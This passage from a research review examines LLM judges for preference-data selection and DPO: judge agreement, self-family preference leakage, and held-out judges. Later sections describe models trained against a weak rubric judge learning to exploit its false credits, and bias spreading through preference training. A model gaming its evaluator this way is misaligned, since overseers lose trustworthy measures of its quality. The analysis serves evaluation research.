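The size rule gave about the same average gain as GPT-4o, and 10 of the 11 tests don't use an LLM judge, so most of the gain on these tests doesn't depend on a judge's preferences. The comparison slightly favours the size rule, because the researchers relabelled the dataset that had already done best on these tests.

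The exception was AlpacaEval 2, where the size rule raised the score from 12.2 to 36.1 and GPT-4o's labels did worse. This is surprising, since the benchmark's judge is also an OpenAI model. Geng and colleagues think the reason is length. GPT-4o probably favoured longer answers when labelling, and the model trained on its labels wrote about 200 characters more per answer, but AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length.

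The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because longer answers lower the corrected score only if they don't win enough extra comparisons to offset the correction. Uncorrected win rates for the two models would show whether that happened.

AlpacaEval scores also didn't reflect a loss of safety, so a model can gain 24 points on AlpacaEval while becoming easier to misuse. The average score on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7 after training with the size rule, and to 79.1 after training on Tülu 3's original preference data, which GPT-4o had labelled.

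### Active selection against random selection

Developers who pay for each label want to spend the money on the most useful pairs. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested whether a common way of choosing them works better than chance. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained writes the answers:

1. The current model writes several answers to each prompt in a batch.
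2. A selection method picks pairs of answers.
3. A judge marks the better answer in each pair.
4. DPO updates the model, and the process repeats with new answers.

Random selection draws the pairs by chance. The active method looks for prompts where the model is unsure what to write, which it measures by the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the model's own answers. Among those prompts, it takes the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward,

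$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Both methods had the same labelling budget and 625 training steps, and the researchers ran each setting three times. They drew prompts from two collections about harmlessness and helpfulness and from UltraFeedback. The judges were three versions of GPT-5 and three reward models: DeBERTa, which is weak; Skywork, which is strong; and Beaver, which specialises in safety.

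One passage in the paper mentions a separate judge for evaluation, but according to the description of the experiments, the judge that labelled the pairs also scored the result. The table gives average harmlessness win rates against the model before DPO, so 50% means no change. Random selection is before the slash and active selection is after it.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
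|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 86.3 / 87.5 | 60.2 / 60.5 | 54.9 / 75.9 |
| DeBERTa | 73.7 / 96.5 | 97.9 / 96.7 | 78.9 / 97.4 |
| Skywork | 77.1 / 72.7 | 60.9 / 61.5 | 73.6 / 72.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 / 78.5 | 85.1 / 66.4 | 68.5 / 65.1 |

The better method depended on the judge. Averaged over all three collections, random selection scored higher in all six comparisons with a GPT-5 judge, seven of nine with DeBERTa, four of nine with Skywork and none of three with Beaver. Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. The clearest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini, where random selection led by 19 points and repeated runs differed by about 1 point.

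On UltraFeedback, the researchers trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-5 judges. Random selection reached 54.7% and active selection 49.0% with GPT-5; 58.1% and 51.6% with GPT-5-mini; and 53.4% and 49.1% with GPT-5-nano. Active selection brought little or no improvement over the starting model, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random selection.

These results don't show what share of the gain survives. Changing the judge changed both the training labels and the final score, so each row of the table describes different trained models. A crossed design, in which every judge scores every model, would avoid this. Others could still run one because Oh and colleagues have released their trained models.

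### What the capability check found

Oh and colleagues also measured how training changed the models' average accuracy on seven standard tests. The next table gives the change in percentage points for the harmlessness runs, again with random selection first.

| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | −1.25 / −0.37 | 0.02 / −0.58 | −9.55 / 0.06 |
| DeBERTa | −11.54 / −0.88 | −5.33 / −2.07 | −12.35 / −0.39 |
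| Skywork | 0.20 / −0.78 | 1.18 / 0.29 | 0.30 / 0.23 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.06 / 1.18 | 0.48 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.79 |

With DeBERTa as the judge and random selection, Qwen3-1.7B won 98% of comparisons but lost more than 5 points of accuracy, with similar results across the three runs. Some models stopped giving usable answers. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama model trained with DeBERTa replied that an election had been fair. In a Gemma run with Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to 4 by step 300. From step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver is a safety model, so it may score empty answers highly because they can't cause harm.

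The largest average losses are harder to interpret because the runs differed widely. For Llama with DeBERTa and random selection, the win rate averaged 73.7% with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Since there were only three runs and a win rate can't exceed 100%, one run must have scored about 29%. If that was also the run that lost most of its accuracy, the judge did detect the damage.

A strong judge can also miss a large drop in accuracy. When Skywork labelled UltraFeedback pairs for Gemma-2B, accuracy under random selection fell by 9.6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 17.1. This suggests that one of the three runs lost nearly 30 points and the other two almost nothing. But the win rates varied so little that all three must have been at least 49%.

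Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help prevent such collapses in fragile models. The harmlessness results for Gemma-2B fit this idea, but the UltraFeedback results don't. With Skywork as the judge, Gemma-2B lost 9.4 points on average under active selection and 9.6 under random selection. With DeBERTa, Llama lost 9.4 under active selection and gained 1.1 under random selection. Each setting had three runs, so a single collapse can change which method looks safer.

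The accuracy tests can show that a model is broken, but not that an intact one became less harmful. For GPT-5-mini, they showed no damage, and win rates were 65% to 86%. It is still unknown how much of that improvement people would notice.

Other selection rules may do better. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) started with labeled pairs and kept the 10% with the smallest reward gap, the opposite of the active rule above. They report that this beat five other selection methods and beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

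Qi and colleagues' explanation is that the model learns most from close pairs. But they rank pairs by the marked answer's reward minus the rejected answer's and keep the sign, so pairs where the scoring model gives the rejected answer the higher reward come first. If that model's scores conflicted with the labels as often as those of the reward model used by Djuhera and colleagues, the selected 10% would consist entirely of such pairs. Qi and colleagues assume that the marked answer has the higher reward, so their argument wouldn't explain why training on those pairs helps.

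### Why agreement between judges is not survival

Researchers often defend a judge by showing that other judges agree with it. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) did this in *Alignment Tampering*, a study of how preference training can spread a bias. They trained a model so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the researchers paired the best with the worst. After DPO on these pairs, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to nearly 100%, and the win rate, also judged by GPT-4.1, rose too.

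To check GPT-4.1's win-rate verdicts, they calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching verdicts and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 with a Gemini model and 0.71 with Claude Sonnet 4. The paper names the Gemini model as 3 Pro in one place and 2.0 Flash in another. Agreement on the full rankings of four answers was weaker. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was about 0.5 with both of the other judges.

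These results suggest that single verdicts are reliable, but they don't show how much of a gain survives. Kappa reflects how often two judges disagree, but not whether their disagreements favour the same model. In an invented example, judge A picks a tuned model over the original in 60% of 1,000 comparisons, with no ties, and judge B disagrees on 115 of the 1,000.

| Direction of the disagreements | Win rate from A | Win rate from B | Kappa |
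|---|---|---|---|
| Split evenly | 60% | about 60% | 0.76 |
| All against the tuned model | 60% | 48.5% | 0.77 |

Under judge A, the tuned model's win rate is 10 points above even. If the judges' disagreements split evenly, the whole gain survives under judge B. If judge B decides against the tuned model in every disagreement, the gain becomes a loss of 1.5 points, yet kappa is slightly higher than with the even split. A researcher who has the verdicts needed for kappa can also calculate the win rate under each judge, and the difference between the two win rates is far more informative than kappa.

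Agreement also can't show what the model learns from correct labels. Hahm and colleagues had 20 people label 1,000 prompts in the same way. In 36% of cases, people's best answer contained "AI" and their worst didn't, while the reverse happened in 1.3%. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 41% and 0.1%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" in 79% of pairs, so it wasn't favoring the word itself. The people and the judge were mostly rewarding better answers, but those answers also tended to contain "AI", and the labels couldn't separate the two.

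### AlpacaEval and human votes for the same model

A model with both kinds of score before and after tuning would allow a more direct comparison. The closest case is Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) tuned in *SimPO* using preference pairs ranked by a reward model called ArmoRM. The paper introduced the tuning method, a variant of DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model.

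| Measure | Original | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 51.1% | 72.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | 38.1% | 65.9% |
| Chatbot Arena, September 2024 | 36th place | 25th place |

Human voters on Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, also ranked the tuned model higher, so the improvement wasn't confined to automated judges. But ranks don't show the size of the gain, because moving up 11 places could take a small or a large improvement, depending on how closely matched the models in between are.

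On the Arena rating scale, a lead of $D$ points corresponds to an expected win rate of $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$. If the same formula holds for AlpacaEval, the two length-controlled win rates imply that the tuned version would beat the original about 71% of the time. If that gain fully survived with human voters, the tuned version would lead by roughly 160 Arena points. The two models' Arena scores, if taken from the same date, would show how close the actual lead is to that estimate.

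Even then, differences other than the judge would affect the ratio. Arena users write their own prompts and compare a model with many opponents, while AlpacaEval uses fixed prompts and one opponent. The tuned model's AlpacaEval answers were also 17% longer. The length-controlled score corrects for this, but a raw human vote does not. A blind human comparison of the two versions on AlpacaEval's prompts would remove the differences in prompts and opponents.

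## Does a judge favour models trained on its own family's output?

A judge often favours models trained on its own family's output, and the effect can be large. A model fine-tuned on another model's answers picks up some of that model's style, and a judge from the same family may rate it more highly than an unrelated judge would. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues measured this mainly for models trained on answers the judge itself had written. In data selection, the judge usually only chooses among existing answers, and one of their smaller experiments comes close to that case.

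### How the leakage score works

Li and colleagues used three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, as both writers and judges. Each model answered the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The team then fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B separately on each set of answers, producing three "student" models per base model. The team started from versions without instruction tuning because that tuning might already have used another model's answers. The judges then compared pairs of students on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

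For writers A and B, let $w_{AB}$ be the win rate of A's student under judge B, and let $m_A$ be the average of $w_{AA}$ and $w_{AB}$. The preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{AA}-m_A}{m_A}+\frac{w_{BB}-m_B}{m_B}\right).$$

Suppose A's student wins 60% of comparisons under judge A and 40% under judge B. Its average win rate is 50%, so its win rate under judge A is 10 points, or 20%, above its average. If there are no ties, B's student likewise wins 60% under judge B and 40% under judge A, so the score is 20%.

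GPT-4o's Mistral student won 55.1% of AlpacaEval comparisons against Gemini's student when GPT-4o judged, and 36.8% when Gemini judged. The score is 18.4%, close to the 18.3-point change in win rate. The two are close only when the students are about equally strong. If a student wins 30% when its teacher judges and 10% when the other teacher does, the change is 20 points but the score is 31%.

A judge that often guesses can also produce a positive score, because guessing pulls every win rate towards 50%, which raises a weak student's win rate. But guessing can only shrink a lead, not reverse it. In the AlpacaEval case each judge put its own student ahead, so the judges must differ in what they prefer.

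### Results for different pairs of judges

The table shows the score in percent, averaged over the two benchmarks. Li and colleagues added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a later experiment.

| Writers and judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8 | 14.8 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
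| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the pair of judges. A score near zero doesn't prove that either judge is unbiased, because GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 may rate the same kinds of answers highly. The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. After Li and colleagues rewrote them, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini with Mistral students rose from 28.7% to 38.7% on Arena-Hard but fell slightly on AlpacaEval.

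The score uses no human verdicts, so it can't show which judge is right. If people preferred Gemini's student 63% of the time, Gemini's verdicts would be accurate and the whole gap would be GPT-4o's error. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Judged against their verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most and Llama least. A win rate on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so this ranking is tentative.

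### Closer relatives and different training methods

Li and colleagues next varied the relation between writer and judge, using Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini families.

| Relation between writer and judge | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6 |
| Writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3 |
| Same series (GPT-4o writes, GPT-4 Turbo judges) | 8.9 |
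| Same family, older series (GPT-4o writes, GPT-3.5 Turbo judges) | 2.8 |

In the second row, an intermediate Mistral model trained on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. Most of the bias persisted even though the second model was never trained on the judge's own text. The higher figure comes from the version in which the intermediate model answered new prompts.

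The drop in the last two rows is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker judge as well as a more distantly related model, and noisier verdicts could also lower the score.

The training method made an even larger difference. Fine-tuning on the writer's answers scored 23.6%, DPO scored 5.2%, and putting four of the writer's answers in the prompt as examples scored −2.7%.

The DPO experiment is the closest to data selection because the judge contributed only labels, not text. Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, then trained it with DPO on pairs of answers in which GPT-4o or Gemini had marked the better one. The score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval. If the two judges disagree on 30% of prompts, the standard errors are about 2.5 and 2 points, so only the Arena-Hard result is clearly above zero.

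A low leakage score doesn't mean that most of a DPO gain survives. The score compares two trained students and doesn't measure how much either improved over the model before DPO. If the labels hardly changed the models, the score would be low even if the entire improvement were specific to one judge. Calculating the surviving share would also require scores from both judges for the starting model.

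Mixing in other data weakens the judge's preference. When Li and colleagues replaced part of the training set with human-written answers or answers from many other models, the score fell roughly in line with the remaining share of text from the model that wrote the original answers. They found no share below which the preference disappeared.

### What the judges respond to

The judges did not seem to recognise answers from models trained on their own output. When asked whether a given answer came from such a model, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, no better than guessing, and they did no better when choosing between two answers. Yet a small classifier based on BERT, an older language model, could tell the three trained models' answers apart with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give about 33%. The answers therefore differ consistently according to which model produced the training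 data, and a judge can reward those differences without identifying their source.

To find out which traces matter, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the answers, removing one kind of feature at a time but keeping the content. They used Gemini 2.0 in place of Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

| Version of the answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
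| Original | 17.5 | 18.8 | 2.3 |
| Style removed | 9.0 | 14.6 | 3.3 |
| Format removed | 9.8 | 14.5 | 1.9 |
| Wording removed | 11.2 | 18.2 | 2.4 |

Style and format account for some of the leakage, but probably less than these drops suggest. Every rewritten answer picked up some of Qwen's style, which may make any two students look more alike. Removing the wording alone cut the GPT and Gemini score by more than a third, though Li and colleagues describe its effect as minor. A rewrite that kept all three features would show how much of the drop comes from rewriting itself.

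Leakage also varied by type of question. It was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming, where judging is more subjective.

### Correcting a judge's verdicts

If a judge's bias is stable, a developer can try to estimate and subtract it. Li and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on comparisons that people had already decided, where one of the answers came from a model related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna. Their measure, error bias, is

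$$\frac{\text{related answer wrongly preferred}}{\text{cases people gave to the other answer}}-\frac{\text{other answer wrongly preferred}}{\text{cases people gave to the related answer}}.$$

A value of zero means that GPT-4 made both kinds of mistake equally often. Without correction, the value was 17.8 percentage points. Warning GPT-4 about the bias barely changed it (18.3), and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. Applying a single correction estimated from held-out examples raised it to 20.7. Contextual calibration, which estimates the correction from held-out examples similar to the case being judged, lowered it to 7.3.

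This reduction is useful, but more than a third of the bias remained. Paraphrasing the text didn't help here (18.7), even though rewriting had lowered the leakage score. A fix that makes two judges agree more with each other may therefore not make either agree more with people. Calibration also needs examples that resemble the new comparisons, and a newly tuned model may write unlike anything in the calibration set.

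### Separating family preference from strength

A judge may rate its own family highly because it favours that family or because the family's models are good. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated these explanations using four open model families. They used one judge from each family, and no judge scored its own answers. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments in total.

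Let $P(j,c)$ be the share of comparisons that judge $j$ awards to family $c$, with a split verdict counting as half. Awuni and colleagues write it as

$$P(j,c)=\tfrac12+b_c+\gamma_{jc},$$

where $b_c$ is the family's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is this judge's extra support for it. The natural test compares a judge's support for its own family $f$ with its support for the other three. But that difference equals $\tfrac43(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$, so a strong family makes its judge look biased. Comparing the support that family $f$ gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three judges leaves $\tfrac43\gamma_{ff}$, and strength drops out.

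| Family | Support from own judge (%) | Average from other judges (%) | Same-family lift (points) | Natural test (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | −0.4 |

Qwen and Yi give the same lift to models trained on their own family's output once model strength is controlled for, although the natural test makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi neutral. The average lift is 6.7 points (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4). It did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues controlled for human verdicts on 248 of the comparisons, though the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled.

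Judges also differ in how sharply they separate strong answers from weak ones, and this method doesn't correct for that. Gemma gives the clearest evidence of a real preference, because its own judge put it above 50% while the other judges put it below 50% on average. More decisive or noisier judging couldn't by itself move it from one side of 50% to the other.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports mixed results from a smaller check. Large Gemma and Llama judges gave smaller models from their own families win rates 3.8 and 2.6 points higher, respectively, than other judges did, while a large Qwen judge gave a smaller Qwen model a win rate 2.8 points lower.

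### Do judges prefer text they find predictable?

A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, or piece of text, so we can measure how predictable an answer is to the judge. Awuni and colleagues did this for the first 400 characters of every answer. On average, judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers.

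Predictable answers also won more often. When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a regression that already controlled for strength, length and style, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116, but remained statistically significant.

This doesn't prove that familiarity causes 61% of the preference. A clear, well-organised answer may be both easier to predict and better, and coefficients in this kind of regression can change when a variable is added, even without a causal link. To test for causation, an experiment would have to change an answer's predictability without changing its quality.

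The evidence from other settings is weaker. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* that self-preference was related to answer length and to how well a judge recognised its own text, but much less to predictability. The link with recognition doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, because a model may recognise its own writing but not a student model's.

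### Measuring self-preference against human ratings

Human ratings offer another way to account for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers. Three trained people also rated every answer on six qualities, such as correctness and completeness. For each judge $j$, the researchers fitted a regression of roughly this form:

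$$\text{judge's score}=a_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j[\text{own answer}]+\lambda[\text{same family}]+\text{error}.$$

Here $S$ is the average human rating, and each bracket equals 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The first term allows for a lenient judge, and $\beta_j$ allows for one that responds too strongly or too weakly to quality. $\gamma_j$ is the bonus the judge gives its own answers. In the researchers' example, $\beta_j$ is 0.8 and $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, so if people rate two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40.

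GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models in their own family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The bonuses were small, around 0.02, but most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a bonus of that size is enough to reverse the ranking of two strong models.

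Some of this bonus may be deserved. Agreement between the raters was low on several qualities, and noisy ratings only partly control for real differences between answers. If GPT-4o's answers are better than the ratings indicate, the quality the ratings missed shows up in the regression as self-preference. The main pattern still held when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for length or replaced the human ratings with scores from judges in other families.

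### Newer judges and contrary evidence

Stronger judges still make this kind of error. Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on criteria that a program can check. When an answer failed a coding test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to mark the test as passed if the answer was its own as it was if the answer came from an unrelated model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8. GPT-5 judged about 97% of all the tests correctly, so its ratio compares small error rates. On medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, measured against a panel of five judges.

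Other work finds that much reported self-preference comes from the judge's uncertainty rather than bias. A judge that can't reliably identify the correct answer will sometimes pick its own wrong answer by chance, and a study that counts only such cases will record a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares these cases with matched answers from other models. Across reproductions of four earlier studies, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half the results lost statistical significance.

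Self-preference may also require text that the judged model wrote itself. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each pick 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. Because the elements were already written, the selections did not reveal the writing style of the model that chose them.

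The models' selections were distinctive enough that a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Even so, the bonus for a judge's own selections was 0.003 points, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.06, after Chae and colleagues accounted for quality and leniency and dropped two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. Judges did score a selection about 0.4 points higher when it was labelled as their own than when it was labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually made it.

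This fits the low leakage scores for DPO and demonstrations, and suggests that a judge is less biased towards data it selected than data it wrote. But the judges in this study scored the selections themselves, not models trained on them. Training on selected data can amplify a slight preference, as Geng and colleagues found with bold headings, and a judge might then reward the amplified version.

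### Choosing a held-out judge

A held-out judge should be unrelated to both the selection judge and the model that wrote the training answers. For example, if Claude selects data from a pool of GPT-written answers, a GPT judge may still favour the model trained on that data, even though GPT took no part in the selection.

Whether this distorts the reported gain depends on the baseline. In TACOS, OpenAI models wrote the answers in both the selected examples and the full collection, so a GPT judge should give both trained models a similar bonus, most of which cancels out when their scores are compared. If a pool has several writers, selection can change each writer's share of the data, as it did when Ivison and colleagues selected by IFD, which favoured GPT-written text. Reporting these shares before and after selection would reveal such a shift.

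A newer version of the same model is a weak check, given the 8.9% score for models within a series. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends using one model family only for evaluation or, if there is a panel of judges, excluding the vote of any judge related to the system being tested. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five families reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

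In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) strictly separated the judge used for training from the judge used for evaluation. They ranked children's stories written by a Gemma model according to how well each story reflected a given culture. A Llama judge supplied all the training labels and guided every choice of settings, while a Yi judge only scored the final rankings. Sorting the stories by Llama's scores gave a ranking quality of 0.689 under Yi, compared with 0.571 for a random order. The same ranking would have received a perfect 1 under Llama's own scores by construction.

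The separation was incomplete because Nahhas and colleagues kept only stories that both judges had given a valid score, about 18,000 of 33,000, so Yi's scoring affected which stories were in the test. The two judges also applied similar rubrics, so the check can't reveal a fault in the criteria they share.

A judge from an unrelated family can have biases of its own. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared four judges' choices between answers to scientific questions with researchers' choices. One standard deviation more citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 points with researchers and by 12.8 points with Skywork, a judge trained on preference data. It had no clear effect with Gemma or Qwen. If Skywork is the held-out judge, a tuned model could lose part of its gain just because it cites more sources.

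The judge must also be stable enough to detect a gain. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the Gemma judge switched its preference to the other answer in 79% of pairs when they swapped the order of the answers. A judge that chose at random would do so half the time, so Gemma was mostly following position. Counting each reversed pair as a tie removes this bias but also hides real differences between the answers. A gain that disappears under such a judge may still be real, so a developer should measure the reversal rate before choosing the judge.

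## What do held-out judges reveal, and what do they miss?

A held-out judge can show whether a gain depends on the judge that produced it. The most detailed evidence comes from the rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, described earlier, which trained a model directly on a judge's scores. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and shifted towards the kind that scored well, over five passes through more than 12,000 prompts. This kind of training gives a model much more opportunity to exploit the judge's errors than data selection does, because data selection can only choose among existing answers. The results probably overstate what data selection would do with the same judge, but they show which errors to look for.

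### Credit that only the training judge gives

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and its reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the training judge accepted. Every 25 training steps, a held-out panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the model's answers to 300 test prompts.

The main measure, the exploitation rate, covers only newly credited criteria, which the training judge accepts now but did not accept 25 steps earlier:

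$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}.$$

Suppose the training judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 5, 3, 1 and 1. If all three panel judges reject the criterion with weight 3 and one of those with weight 1, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. A criterion that only two of the three reject doesn't count toward the rate, so the rate is a conservative measure of wrong credits.

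| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

When Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak judge also rose by about 25 points in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

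The starting levels mostly reflect the weak judge's ordinary mistakes. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted about 20% of all science criteria, according to the panel's majority. The rise is better evidence that the model is learning to exploit the judge, but the model may instead be running out of criteria that it can learn to satisfy properly. In that case, the rate goes up even if the number of false credits stays the same.

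Some of the gain can be real even when the exploitation rate is high. In medicine, the panel's score for the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379, then slipped to 0.360, so most of the improvement remained.

The 15% to 28% under the strong judge is harder to interpret. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared verdicts on single criteria with those of medical and science experts, the panel members did barely better than GPT-OSS-120B. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the credits.

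HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, supports the main finding. GPT-4.1 graded the models on 1,000 of these conversations. With the weak training judge, the score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25% of the gain, but their scores work out to 19%. The peak is partly luck because it is the best of several checkpoints, but all five later checkpoints scored lower. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. The final gain was about 60% larger with the strong judge than with the weak one, on a test that neither had graded.

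The false credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36% of cases, the training judge accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, such as one of two required facts.
- In 35%, it credited something that the answer implied but never stated.
- In 29%, it accepted a related idea, or the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the share of each type was nearly the same. A stronger judge seems to make the same kinds of mistake less often, which is a reason to expect some of them from a held-out judge too. GPT-5.4 described each error and a smaller version of it sorted the errors by type, so the exact proportions depend on those models.

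### A new judge with the old rubric

All the panel's checks so far used the training rubrics. To test the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical model trained with the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the original model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three judges preferred the original model on 78.4%. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison ended in a tie, the panel's majority preferred the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it.

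The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is how the rubrics assign points. About 90% of their weight went to criteria that an answer meets by including something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Less than 9% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. A model can gain points by writing more, and the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

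A held-out judge that uses the old rubric can catch misapplied criteria but not missing ones, in data selection as well as in training.

The 78.4% figure depends on the wording of the second test. Judges without the rubric were still told to rate conciseness, pay special attention to false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions favour the original model, whose answers were about a third as long. People would have to compare the answers to settle which set of instructions is closer to what readers want.

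The result was also weaker on HealthBench, whose rubrics give 22.5% of their weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the original model on 57% of the prompts without ties and rated it only slightly higher overall, at 4.64 against 4.41. Yet the trained model's HealthBench score had risen from 0.21 to 0.31, a large gain on a benchmark with different prompts, a different judge and rubrics by different writers.

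### Following two judges through training

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to new prompts. Claude cost about 20 times as much per token, which made it practical for periodic checks but not for training. The researchers tracked the gap between the two scores and the overclaim rate, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected.

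In an ordinary run with an 8-billion-parameter model on medical prompts, the scores given by Claude and GPT-4o-mini both rose at first. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to 44. On science prompts, Claude's score fell by more than 20 points after its peak, and late in training every answer reached the maximum length.

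Yang and colleagues correctly argue that a fixed bias in Claude can't explain the divergence, because a judge that always scores 10 points too low would still give higher scores as the answers improved. But if Claude penalizes long, repetitive answers especially heavily, its score could fall too steeply as the model learns to write them. The divergence alone doesn't show which judge is wrong, but the shift toward such answers makes GPT-4o-mini the more likely one.

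Their remedy is to leave out a random part of each rubric at every training step, so no single criterion is guaranteed to be present. The table compares ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter model with training that leaves out about half the criteria. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Measure (%) | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: half left out | Science: full rubric | Science: half left out |
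|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Claude score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late Claude score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Late gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
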